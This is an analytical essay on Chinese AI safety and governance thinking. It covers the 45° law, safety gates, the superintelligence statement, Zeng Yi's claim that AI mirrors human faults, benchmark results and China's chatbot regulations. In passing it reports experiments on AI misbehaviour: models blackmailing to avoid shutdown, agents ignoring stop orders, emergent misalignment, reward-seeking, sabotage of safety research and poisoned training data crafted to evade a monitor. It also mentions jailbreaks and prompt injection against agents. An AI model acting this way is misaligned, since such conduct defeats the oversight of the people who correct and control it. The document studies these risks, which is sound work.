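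The graph has two warning lines below the diagonal. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stricter tests and safeguards. The red line marks possible catastrophe. The paper's five examples are AI that copies or improves itself autonomously, seeks power, helps people develop weapons, carries out cyberattacks or deceives. These examples come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists.

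To get back to the diagonal, Yang and colleagues propose a "causal ladder" of safety techniques with three layers:

- **Approximate alignment** trains a model on examples of good behaviour and removes harmful or private data from what it has learned.
- **Intervention** lets people or other models inspect and correct a model's reasoning. It includes training on human feedback and research into what happens inside the model.
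- **Reflection** has a model consider what would have happened if it had chosen differently, and correct itself.

They also define five levels of trustworthiness, which concern perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration with people and other AI systems. In late 2024 they placed most language models on the lowest level and OpenAI's o1-preview on the second. The higher levels rely more and more on reflection. This is a weakness if Andrew Yao is right that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people, because a model that deceives its testers could also misreport its reflections.

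The governance proposals lack detail. The paper calls for managing AI from development to retirement, involving all the affected groups, directing AI towards social benefit and treating AI safety as a global public good. Each proposal gets a short paragraph, and none assigns anyone to measure the two axes or stop a model that has fallen too far below the line.

Suppose, for example, that a company's model scores 40 on both a capability test and a safety test, which puts it on the diagonal. A year later its successor scores 60 for capability and 50 for safety. Because capability has risen by 20 points and safety by only 10, the path has climbed at about 27° instead of 45°. After another year the scores are 80 and 55, so that year's climb is only 14° and the gap has grown to 25 points. Under the law, the first year might count as a temporary deviation, but by the second the company should hold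 capability back or put much more work into safety until the gap closes.

### Two axes without a common unit

The example works only because both tests happen to use a 100-point scale. Safety and capability have no natural common unit, so nobody can say what an equal improvement in both would be. Suppose the safety score is the percentage of harmful requests that the model refuses. The company could switch to an easier set of requests, on which the first model still scores 40 but its successor scores 60 instead of 50. The path would then climb at 45°, although neither model had become safer.

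Even on honest tests, equal gains in safety and capability could still let the danger grow. If a more capable model does twice as much damage each time it fails, its failure rate must halve to keep the expected damage the same. Cutting the rate from 10% to 5% would do that while adding only five points to a safety score, whereas cutting it from 60% to 50% would add ten points and still leave the expected damage two thirds higher.

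Later work has tried to apply the law without solving this problem. *R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), another paper from Shanghai AI Laboratory, plotted leading models by their benchmark scores. The models scored higher on capability than on safety, which the paper takes as evidence that safety is lagging. But a model that scores 80 on a coding test and 60 on a safety test may have taken a harder safety test. Trends are better evidence. If capability scores keep rising on the same tests while safety scores stand still, safety is falling behind, whatever units the tests use.

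Sun and colleagues also turn the law into a procedure. Developers first verify that a system is within a safety margin, then make sure each upgrade stays within it. If a system crosses a red line, they halt, redefine the margin and start again from a verified version. Sun and colleagues compare this to mathematical induction, in which a proof for one step carries over to every later step. But their methods for keeping upgrades safe are mostly simulated attacks and feedback, which can miss problems. If each upgrade had a 1% chance of slipping outside the margin unnoticed, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of 50 upgrades did so.

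There is some evidence that safety training need not make a model less capable. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes a model trained to follow the law, which beat the model it was built from by an average of 13.45% across seven general benchmarks. However, general benchmarks cannot show that safety and capability grew at the same rate. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph on AI that acts in the physical world, adopts a looser version of the law, in which safety and capability should advance together over the long term but may fluctuate in the short term. Because this version sets no time limit, a company could describe almost any lead in capability as a short-term fluctuation.

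The best reply to the objection about units is that the red line doesn't need any. Testers can check whether a model copies itself without permission, and they don't have to compare the result with its mathematics score. But a developer who stops when a model shows a forbidden behaviour is no longer balancing two rates of growth. Avoiding that behaviour has become a condition for continuing, which is closer to what Zeng wants.

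### Balance, gate or prohibition

The company in the example, which scores 60 for capability and 50 for safety, would face different rules under each approach. Under the 45° law, it could train the next model as long as it expected safety to catch up. With a gate, it could not train that model until it met a safety standard, such as a score of 60. A prohibition on superintelligence would not affect it, because its model is nowhere near superintelligence.

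Zeng's phrase about maximising safety before moving up makes safety a condition for moving up, but doesn't specify how safe is safe enough. Developers can nearly always make a model a little safer, so if they followed the phrase strictly, they would never move on. Some companies have made the idea more concrete. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), developers' safety frameworks set capability thresholds that trigger limits on deployment and a commitment to pause if safeguards fall behind. The weakness is that each company writes its own framework and decides whether it has passed.

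Zeng goes further on superintelligence. He told Sanders that he and Xue Lan had signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for prohibiting superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, as well as "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed the statement. The institute is an American organisation that campaigns on AI risk, and Tegmark is its president.

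The Future of Life Institute released the statement on 22 October 2025. Its newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* lists Andrew Yao and Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), among the signatories. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* adds Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu who now directs an AI institute at Tsinghua.

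Zhang Peng's signature is the most surprising, because his company, Zhipu, builds frontier models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) checked eight leading AI companies and found no other chief executive who had signed, and nobody from DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. But signing may not restrict Zhipu much. Three weeks before the statement's release, Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030* (2025) reported his view that superintelligence might arrive by 2030 but would probably surpass humans only in some respects. Such a system would not count as superintelligence under the statement, so Zhipu could build it without breaking the pledge.

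Critics call the statement a ban. According to Hardin, Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist who signed it, replied that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. He is right that the prohibition is conditional, since it ends when its conditions are met. But those conditions are much harder to meet than a company's own test, because scientists outside the company and the public have to agree, and the public may refuse for reasons unrelated to safety.

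The statement doesn't specify which public it means. In an American poll the institute released with the statement, 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. The Chinese public is much more optimistic about AI, so public buy-in could come earlier in China than in the US.

Zeng's two positions are compatible. Developers could pass through a series of gates as they improve ordinary AI, and stop altogether before superintelligence. But it is hard to know where to stop, because developers reach new capabilities gradually and nobody knows which upgrade would produce a superintelligence. A prohibition therefore needs gates well below that level, or developers could reach it before anyone notices.

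The newest Chinese-led advice is milder than either position. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report that Zeng co-led with researchers from Renmin University and Cambridge, agrees that humanity lacks rigorous guarantees that superintelligence would remain controllable. It recommends that research, deployment and use on the path to superintelligence be "approached cautiously until adequate safety and controllability have been established", but doesn't call for a halt. Six months earlier, Zeng had told Sanders that "we should stop superintelligence". The report's contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Baidu and the government think tank CAICT, and probably not all of them wanted to go that far.

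The report's more specific advice is mostly about deployment. It recommends that companies test models for dangerous capabilities before release, with thresholds set in advance and a way to shut the system down. These measures may come too late, since the report also describes 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which models affected real outside systems while the companies were still testing them, and safeguards that apply only to public release would not have stopped either.

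### What would waiting cost?

The most obvious objection to a gate or a prohibition is that it delays benefits. Advanced AI might cure diseases, and people would die waiting for those cures. Sun and colleagues make a milder objection, warning that putting safety too far ahead of capability may stall innovation. Supporters of the statement reply that developers can build specialised tools for medicine and energy without building a superintelligence. Zeng adds that people can recover from a delay but perhaps not from a catastrophe.

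Zeng's reply depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Suppose advanced AI would bring equal benefits every year for 100 years, and a catastrophe would wipe them all out. Waiting one year gives up a hundredth of the benefits, so it is worthwhile if the extra safety work lowers the risk by more than about one percentage point. Someone who thinks the whole risk is below 1% would therefore not wait. But several years' delay might be worthwhile for someone who accepts the 10 to 20% chance of human extinction that Sanders attributed to the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, provided the time produced real progress on safety. This calculation leaves out everything else a catastrophe would destroy, which strengthens the case for waiting, and rivals who carry on while others wait, which weakens it.

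Another objection is that safety researchers need capable models to study. Nobody can learn to detect deception from a model that is too simple to deceive. Safety and capability research are also hard to separate, and *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives examples of each advancing the other. It recommends judging research by whether it improves the balance between safety and capabilities, an idea that predates the 45° law by two years.

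This is a good argument against stopping all development, but a weaker one against a gate. Researchers already have models that resist shutdown and resort to blackmail in experiments, and they can study these before anyone trains a stronger one. What they learn may not carry over to much more capable systems, and Zeng himself expects this problem with training on human feedback. That is a reason to take small steps with thorough study between them, but not to take the next step before the study is finished.

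The hardest objection to answer is that nobody has agreed how much safety is enough. The World Internet Conference report sets no quantitative thresholds for urgency or potential consequences, and the superintelligence statement doesn't specify how broad a "broad scientific consensus" must be. Other industries manage without perfect safety. Aviation regulators, for example, require that a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. They can estimate such rates because engineers know how aircraft parts fail and have decades of flight records, but there are no records of how superintelligences fail.

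A workable standard for today's models would be less ambitious. Before a company trains its next model, regulators or independent testers could decide which dangerous behaviours to test for and how, so that the company couldn't pick an easier test afterwards. Few governments are ready to enforce this. The World Internet Conference report assessed 24 countries and found that only about a fifth had relatively stable arrangements for reducing risks, restricting what AI systems may do and controlling their deployment.

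## Is AI a mirror of society?

Zeng Yi thinks that AI's dangerous behaviour comes from people. At the Capitol panel, Max Tegmark described an experiment in which a model learned that an executive was about to shut it down, found out from company email that he was having an affair, and threatened to tell his wife. Zeng later said that such behaviour was "not really from AI". His explanation, in the transcript that Pekingnology published, contains three separate claims:

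- Every known AI safety threat has a counterpart in human behaviour.
- AI systems learn these threats from human data.
- People must therefore treat other beings better if they want AI to treat them well.

None of these claims follows from the one before it. People and AI may behave alike for different reasons, and even if AI did learn its faults from people, it might not become kinder if people did.

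### What ForesightSafety Bench measured

The figure of 94 threats comes from *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests that Zeng's institute released in February 2026. It divides the threats into 20 areas. Seven cover basic safety, from hate speech to agents that ignore their users. Five cover newer dangers, such as robots that injure people and AI that copies itself. The other eight cover particular sectors, such as finance and healthcare.

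The team tested 22 American and Chinese models, though not every model on every pillar. In most cases it used another model, GPT-4o, to judge whether an answer was unsafe. For some pillars it also used five jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, such as by asking it to play a character without rules. The table gives the average rate of unsafe answers for the safest and the least safe model in each area.

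| Area | Without jailbreaks | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content (six pillars) | 0% to 12% | 0.1% to 45% |
| Science | 23% to 29% | 2% to 55% |
| Robots | 9% to 69% | not reported |
| Social behaviour, such as deception | 22% to 66% | not reported |
| Environment | 0% to 11% | 0% to 59% |
| Catastrophic and existential risks | 12% to 68% | not reported |
| Particular sectors (eight pillars) | 0% to 19% | 0% to 39% |

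Tong and colleagues give separate scores instead of an average for the remaining pillar, which covers agents. Every model cheated less than 2% of the time on coding tasks that nobody could complete honestly. But when people told agents to stop in the middle of a task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 disobeyed in 2% of cases and GPT-5.2 in all of them.

Models did best on familiar harms such as hate speech, probably because companies have trained them for years to refuse such requests. They did much worse on newer dangers. On the test for "loss of human agency", which measures whether a model encourages people to leave their thinking and decisions to AI, 17 of the 22 models gave unsafe answers more than 80% of the time. No model was the safest in every category. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rates of unsafe answers for social behaviour and catastrophic risks but the highest for robots.

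Some of these numbers are rough. The institute wrote only 140 cases for seven kinds of social misbehaviour, about 20 for each, so a single answer can move a score by five percentage points. In the science tests, jailbreaks made some models look safer. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell from 25% to 2%, perhaps because it recognised the well-known jailbreaks and refused any request that used them.

The most discussed result is that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 tuned for long reasoning, was less safe than its base model on most pillars. Its rate of harmful content was 12% without jailbreaks and 45% with them, compared with 0.3% and 10% for the base model. It also ignored every order to stop, while the base model ignored a third of them. Tong and colleagues call this "inverse degradation" and suggest that extreme reasoning ability crowds out safety.

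One pair of models is too little evidence for that. DeepSeek may simply have given Speciale less safety training. Speciale was safer than its base model on catastrophic risks, with an average rate of 37% against 56%. On the test for unauthorised self-copying, its rate was 10%, compared with 83% for the base model.

The comparison also complicates the claim that AI mirrors society. The two models presumably learned from much the same human text, so the differences between them probably come from what DeepSeek did afterwards.

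### Does every threat have a human counterpart?

*ForesightSafety Bench* lists 94 threats, but its main text describes the tests and results without matching any of the threats to human behaviour. The only evidence here that each threat has a human counterpart is Zeng's statement to the panel that his institute found this.

He is probably right about most of the list, but only because of how his colleagues built it. Thirty of the threats concern harmful content, including stalking, financial crime and insults. Another 24 concern misconduct in particular sectors, such as faking research data or discriminating against job applicants. Each of these threats has a human counterpart because the danger is that a model will help someone do what people already do. For the tests they wrote themselves, the researchers also drew their first examples from laws, game theory and social psychology, which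 all describe human behavior, including misconduct.

Self-copying is harder to match with human behavior, because a person cannot put a working copy of himself on a thousand computers overnight. Zeng could compare this with having children or founding a colony, but if comparisons this loose count, it is hard to imagine a threat that has no match. He could make the claim testable by publishing the full list of matches and a rule for deciding when a threat has none.

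A match between AI and human behaviour also wouldn't show where the AI's behaviour came from. Tegmark gave the panel another explanation for AI that resists shutdown, which he credited to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. A sufficiently smart system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards. People also try to stay alive, but an AI could do so without having learned it from them.

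Zeng told the panel that AI had not yet done anything harmful that people had not done first. Even if this is true, it offers little reassurance about superintelligence, which by definition could do things people cannot.

### What models learn from text

Researchers can test whether AI learns its faults from human data. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train a language model to predict huge amounts of text, most of it written by people. They then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems, partly by fine-tuning it on a smaller set of examples. If Zeng is right, changing the text at either stage should change how the model behaves.

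*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four versions of a fairly small model from scratch. One version learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from web text with most material about AI removed, including stories about evil machines. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the training text and showed AI systems behaving badly for one version and well for the other. The researchers then described situations to each model and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers would want. For example, a model could design its successor to follow the developers' goals or secretly make the successor loyal to the model itself.

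The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Without the AI text, the rate fell to 31%. With the added stories of bad AI it rose to 51%, and with the stories of good AI it fell to 9%. The good stories worked equally well on questions about situations the documents had not covered, where the rate fell from 40% to 6%. The bad stories made no difference on those questions.

This is good evidence that text affects behaviour, but the evidence is stronger for the good stories than for the bad ones. Every question had two possible answers, so random guessing would have produced the misaligned one half the time. The ordinary model's 45% and the 51% after the bad stories are both close to that. After further training, the model that had learned from the bad stories chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad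 behaviour may make it easier to train away later.

Fine-tuning can have more dramatic effects. For the 2025 paper *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, and sometimes recommended that AI enslave humanity. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow fault to general misbehaviour.

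Training data can make a model misbehave even when it looks harmless. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude to corrupt a small research model with data that could get past a monitor like those Anthropic uses to screen its own training data. Claude could practise against the monitor and eventually succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. However, this data came from an AI acting on instructions.

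Training data can make a model misaligned without describing any wrongdoing. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, a Chinese open-weight model, on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness. The model gave misaligned answers to 4% of unrelated questions after training on mildly wrong mathematics, and to more than 60% after training on the most absurd mathematics.

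Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think the misalignment comes from training a model to say what it doesn't believe. They tested this with 12 recent news events. One version of the training data instructed the model to assert a false outcome and never admit it was false. The other gave a coherent story in which the false outcome had really happened. The story caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events, and the models that still believed the truth after training tended to misbehave most.

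The examples of bad arithmetic contained no malice, so the model could not have copied its malicious answers from them. It may have drawn on something it learned in pretraining, where liars and villains are common. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* gives some support to this idea. Soligo et al. (2026) found that models learn general misalignment more easily than a single narrow fault, and that the general version has more influence on how a model handles pretraining text.

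Not everyone accepts that the model takes on a villain's character. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that models behaved worst on questions that resembled the harmful examples they had learned from. Bad behaviour tended to decrease as questions became less similar to those examples, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and bad behaviour across 12 combinations of model and data. The researchers found no general direction towards misalignment that carried over from one model to another.

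On both accounts, the training data matter, but a model does not simply mirror how much evil they contain. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one 5% of a harmful dataset made up to 60% of a model's answers misaligned, while training on a different 5% made only 20% misaligned.

### What models learn from reward

Models also learn from rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the result, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. The model may learn to do the task well or only to get high scores, and the two look the same until the grader rewards something the developers don't want.

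Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish models that care about their developers' wishes from models that seek reward. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that cares about its developers' wishes should keep the promise when it believes the leadership wants honesty, while a reward-seeking model should do whatever it believes the grader rewards.

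The models came from different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. At an early stage, a model that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. At a late stage, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

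Højmark and colleagues saw a similar trend in 14 coding tests of harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the models sided more with the grader against users and leadership. When the documents described a conflict only between users and leadership, the models' preferences changed little.

This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model focus more on its grader. The early and late models had the same pretraining, so human text alone cannot explain the change. The results don't show how OpenAI's released o3 would behave, because these versions lacked safety training. The results also come mainly from coding, where tests make it unusually clear what will earn a reward.

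Zeng could reply that the models learned about examiners, and how to please them, from human text. That is probably true of o3, but not of a much simpler system that Højmark and colleagues mention, which learned to play a video game through reinforcement learning. Its developers rewarded it for collecting a coin, but the coin had always been on the right, so it learned to run to the right instead. It learned this wrong goal without a human example to copy, so Zeng's claim that all the threats come from human data is too strong.

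Learning to chase rewards can also lead to wider misbehaviour. The AI researcher Owain Evans told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours about a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during its training at Anthropic. When Anthropic then asked it to help with real safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) also produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*.

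A weaker version of Zeng's claim still holds. Language models probably learn most of their ways of misbehaving from human text, and changing that text can change how often they misbehave. But rewards can also produce misbehaviour or make it worse. In Tegmark's blackmail example, the model may well have learned how blackmail works from text, but it could have acted to avoid shutdown simply because it had a task to finish. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes.

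People also design the rewards, so Zeng could reasonably extend the metaphor and say that AI mirrors human incentives as well as human writing. A company that grades a model only on finished tasks will tend to get a model that pursues little besides finishing tasks. But the remedy for this is a better grader, which general moral improvement won't provide.

### Ants and altruistic machines

Zeng's ethical argument begins with his warning that a superintelligence might see people the way people see ants. If people can't be kind to other forms of life, he asked in a statement that Sanders read out, "why should the superintelligence of the future treat humans with kindness?"

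Zeng had developed the comparison in a lecture at Peking University in November 2025, which Yenching Academy's *Zeng Yi* summarises. When he asked chatbots about ants and people, they usually listed ways to use ants, for instance as medicine, animal feed or an ingredient in jam. He thought these answers reflected a human habit of judging other species by their usefulness. He would rather people learned from how ants organise their society, and he asked whether those who worry about superintelligence had ever thought of protecting ants.

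At the panel, Zeng described the future he wants as a "symbiotic society" of humans, animals, other living things and perhaps AI minds. People would give up their place at the top of the hierarchy and become more empathetic towards animals. They could then teach AI compassion and moral intuition, until it became "super altruistic" and cared for humans even though they were weaker. Zeng doesn't think today's AI could do this, so his plan depends on a scientific breakthrough.

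Zeng said that he "respectfully" disagreed with David Krueger about this future. Krueger had also used humanity's treatment of animals as a comparison, but to forecast how superintelligence would treat people. He said that people regularly wipe out species whose habitats are in the way of some project, and that superintelligence would most likely do the same to people. Zeng took the comparison as a description of human values today, which people can still change. Krueger replied that the future was not fixed and could be very good, but he still thought that it would probably go wrong if companies continued as they were. He wanted more time to solve the technical problems and to work out how people would live if AI did all the jobs.

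Kindness would do less to prevent the outcome Krueger forecasts. A builder with a project and the power to carry it out may pour concrete over an anthill without hating ants or having learned cruelty from anyone. To prevent a superintelligence from treating people the same way, its developers would have to give it the right goals, and Krueger told the panel that nobody knows how to do this reliably.

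The main objection to Zeng's argument is that human virtue need not transfer to a machine. A model learns from its training, so its developers' good character affects it only if they can express that character in data and rewards. Kind engineers who use a flawed grader could still produce a model that breaks its promises. Even if everyone became compassionate tomorrow, models could still be trained on books and web pages that record centuries of cruelty.

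Human virtue may not be necessary either. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the documents that reduced misaligned choices to 9% came from other AI models, which wrote about 15 million documents for the project. The method worked without people first treating animals better. This gives Zeng good reason to hope that developers can teach AI better behaviour by example, but it weakens his argument that humanity must improve itself first.

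Even a truly altruistic superintelligence might not suit people. People kill tens of billions of land animals for food every year, and an AI that cared about every member of Zeng's symbiotic society might decide to stop them, by force if necessary. Zeng might welcome some of this, but many people would call it loss of control.

Human character could still affect AI through the decisions people make, whatever the training text contains. For example, whether a company delays a dangerous model depends partly on whether its leaders care more about other people than about winning. This is a more plausible reason to want better people, although it applies mainly to the few who run AI companies and governments.

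### Knowing and acting

Zeng also supported his argument with the ideas of Wang Yangming (1472–1529), a Confucian philosopher and official. Wang taught the unity of knowledge and action (*zhi xing he yi*, 知行合一). In his view, someone who can say what is right but doesn't do it does not yet really know it. For example, a son who can explain the duty to care for his parents but neglects them does not yet really know that duty.

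Near the end of his life, Wang summed up his teaching in four lines. The mind in itself is beyond good and evil. Good and evil appear when intentions arise. Innate moral knowledge (*liangzhi*, 良知) is the ability to tell them apart. Putting things right means doing good and removing evil.

Zeng applied these lines to AI one by one. Before training, a model is neither good nor evil, and human data then introduce both. The third step would be for AI to know good and evil, and the fourth for it to do good and eliminate evil. The transcript gives the third step as "no good and no evil", but Zeng almost certainly said "know", since he was following Wang's third line.

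The comparison does not hold at that third step. Wang thought that everyone is born with moral knowledge, which selfish desires can obscure but not destroy. Current AI, as Zeng describes it, has no such knowledge to recover, so Wang's philosophy gives Zeng a reason to believe that people can improve but not that machines can.

Zeng also used Wang's idea for another purpose, and it is more useful there. By Wang's standard, a government that says AI is dangerous but does nothing about it doesn't really know that AI is dangerous. Zeng told the panel that the world already agrees that AI should not control nuclear weapons and now needs concrete, technically feasible measures to act on that agreement.

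### Shannon Vallor's mirror

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, also compares AI to a mirror in *The AI Mirror* (2024) but draws different conclusions. She and Zeng agree that today's AI has no mind and reflects human faults. Vallor thinks the main danger is that people will mistake the reflection for a thinker and trust it more than themselves. AI learns from records of what people have done, so a society that lets it make decisions will tend to repeat its past, including its injustices.

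Vallor also worries about virtue, but her concern is that people will lose it. People acquire and keep the skill of moral judgement through practice, and they get less practice when they leave hard choices to machines. She rejects predictions of doom from superintelligent machines, while Zeng takes that danger seriously enough to want development stopped.

Their policy advice differs accordingly. Besides the halt, Zeng wants research into AI that can really understand and care, and international measures that governments can carry out. Vallor wants people to keep responsibility for moral and political decisions, and to redirect technology towards caring for one another and repairing the damage they have done. She would probably object to Zeng's altruistic superintelligence even if it worked, because people who could rely on a machine's compassion would have less reason to practise their own.

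## How does China regulate AI?

When Senator Sanders asked at the Capitol panel what China was doing to regulate the risks of AI, Xue Lan replied that China tries to balance innovation and safety through what he calls agile and adaptive governance. China has no comprehensive AI law, so in practice it governs AI through a collection of separate rules. These rules place heavy requirements on companies that offer chatbots to the public, but much lighter ones on companies that train powerful models and use them only internally.

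### Agile and adaptive governance

Agile governance has two parts besides quick, imperfect rules that officials revise later, according to the transcript in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), published by I-AIIG, Xue's institute at Tsinghua. Government and companies stop playing "cat and mouse" and work on the risks together. Regulators also avoid heavy punishment where a nudge may work, "except for clear danger to public interests".

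Adaptive governance concerns the order in which a government makes rules. As Xue said, China now regulates one technology at a time, writing regulations for each as it appears. He said that China had first set out general principles and then passed basic laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, but the Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017, two years before the national expert committee he chairs published its AI principles.

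China's response to ChatGPT reflects both ideas. OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023. Regulators softened the rules before issuing the final Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services that July. The draft required generated content to be true and accurate, which no company can guarantee with a language model, and set fines of up to 100,000 yuan. The final version calls on companies to take effective steps to improve accuracy and omits those fines.

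Officials responded just as fast to OpenClaw in 2026, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers. AI Safety in China records the sequence. The industry ministry's vulnerability database issued a warning in early February. In March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick the agent into leaking data, and the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the program's mascot. TC260 then drafted a guide to installing, using and removing OpenClaw. By May, about three months after the first warning, the CAC and other departments had issued opinions on agents in general. The speed was partly luck, because work on agent standards had begun before OpenClaw became popular.

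### Following one chatbot through the system

The 2023 measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't apply to a company whose language model is used only by its own staff. Before the company can release the model as a free public chatbot, it needs a security assessment and a filing with the CAC. The measures require both for any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, and a general-purpose chatbot could do either.

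The company can carry out the security assessment itself. China's standards allow developers to hire an outside assessor, as The Straits Times notes, but don't oblige them to. The tests follow a TC260 document from February 2024, which the committee later developed into the national standard with its list of 31 risks. For the training data, staff check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. For the chatbot itself, the company prepares three sets of questions:

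- **General questions.** The set has at least 2,000 questions and covers all 31 risks. Testers put at least 1,000 of them to the chatbot, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- **Questions it should refuse.** The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of a sample from a set of 500 or more.
- **Questions it should answer.** These cover subjects such as Chinese history, culture and political institutions. The chatbot may refuse no more than 5% of them.

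The third set closes an obvious loophole. Without it, a company could pass by making its chatbot refuse every question that mentions politics.

The company then sends its results, questions and list of blocked keywords to the provincial office of the CAC. Officials get access to the chatbot and can ask it their own questions before the case goes to the national regulator. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed this process. A business that builds an app on someone else's filed model goes through a simpler registration.

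Since September 2025 the chatbot has also had to comply with the Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content. If it makes a picture, for example, the company must add a label that people can see and another in the file's metadata that software can read. When a user posts the picture on a social network, the network must check the metadata and tell other users that AI made it. If the metadata is missing but the user says AI made the picture, the network marks it as possibly AI-generated. If the user doesn't say so but the network finds other traces of AI, it marks the picture as suspected AI-generated content. Stripping out the metadata is illegal but easy, so the labels mostly help with content from people who aren't trying to deceive anyone.

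Now suppose that, a month after launch, users find a prompt that makes the chatbot produce banned content. The company must stop the output, remove what it can, fix the model and report the incident to the regulator. If the company has broken the cybersecurity, data security or personal information laws, officials can impose the penalties in those laws. Otherwise they start by warning or publicly criticizing the company and setting a deadline to fix the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses to comply or the case is serious.

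People harmed by AI can also sue. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes a recent opinion in which the Supreme People's Court applied a fault-based approach to generative AI software, meaning a victim has to show that the provider was at fault. The court added in its official commentary that the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developer and provider owe relative to its user. The court set a harsher standard for robots and other physical AI.

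Xue's description therefore fits the penalties better than the rules for launching a chatbot. A warning followed by a deadline is a nudge, but a company whose chatbot fails the filing process can't lawfully offer it to the public. Chinese regulators already use the kind of gate for political content that Zeng Yi wants for dangerous capabilities.

### Binding rules and advice

The title of a Chinese document usually shows how much legal force it has. "Measures" are rules that regulators can enforce. "Opinions" set out policy for officials and companies to follow but carry no penalties of their own. TC260's guides and frameworks are advice.

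| Instrument | Published | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures | July 2023 | Binding |
| Labelling measures | March 2025 | Binding |
| Emergency-response guidelines | September 2025 | Advisory |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | October 2025 | Law, but with no new duties for AI developers |
| Measures on human-like interactive services | April 2026 | Binding |
| Opinions on AI agents | May 2026 | Advisory |
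| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Advisory |

Article 20, the first clause on AI in the Cybersecurity Law, commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethics guidelines and strengthening risk monitoring. *AI Safety in China* describes it as a policy signal, because it creates no binding obligations for developers and appears in a chapter about what the state will promote. A less noticed change in the same revision raised the maximum fine for the gravest breaches to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). This may matter more to the Hangzhou company, because regulators can punish some breaches of the generative AI measures under the Cybersecurity Law.

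The April 2026 measures are a clear example of adaptive governance, in which regulators respond to a new product with a new regulation. They cover chatbots that imitate a human personality, such as AI companions. Officials worry that lonely users and children will come to depend on these chatbots. The draft that the CAC released for comment in December 2025 required companies to remind users that they were talking to a machine, suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and have an employee take over if a user spoke of suicide.

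The opinions on agents are closer to Zeng and Xue's concerns. According to The Straits Times, the opinions list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities. They also say developers should get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. An agent that takes hundreds of small steps an hour can't ask its user about each one, so someone must still decide which steps need approval.

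TC260's emergency-response guidelines sort AI incidents into harmful content, data security and cyberattacks, and grade them at four levels. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security would be level 1, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data would be level 2. Under the guidelines, companies should prepare response teams and hold drills, contain incidents by suspending the service or retraining the model, and notify regulators of significant incidents. But the cyberattacks described are mainly attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with a model, so there is no obvious category for an AI agent breaking into another company's computers on its own initiative.

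### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 has published a new version of its framework every September since 2024, and each has treated loss of control as less remote.

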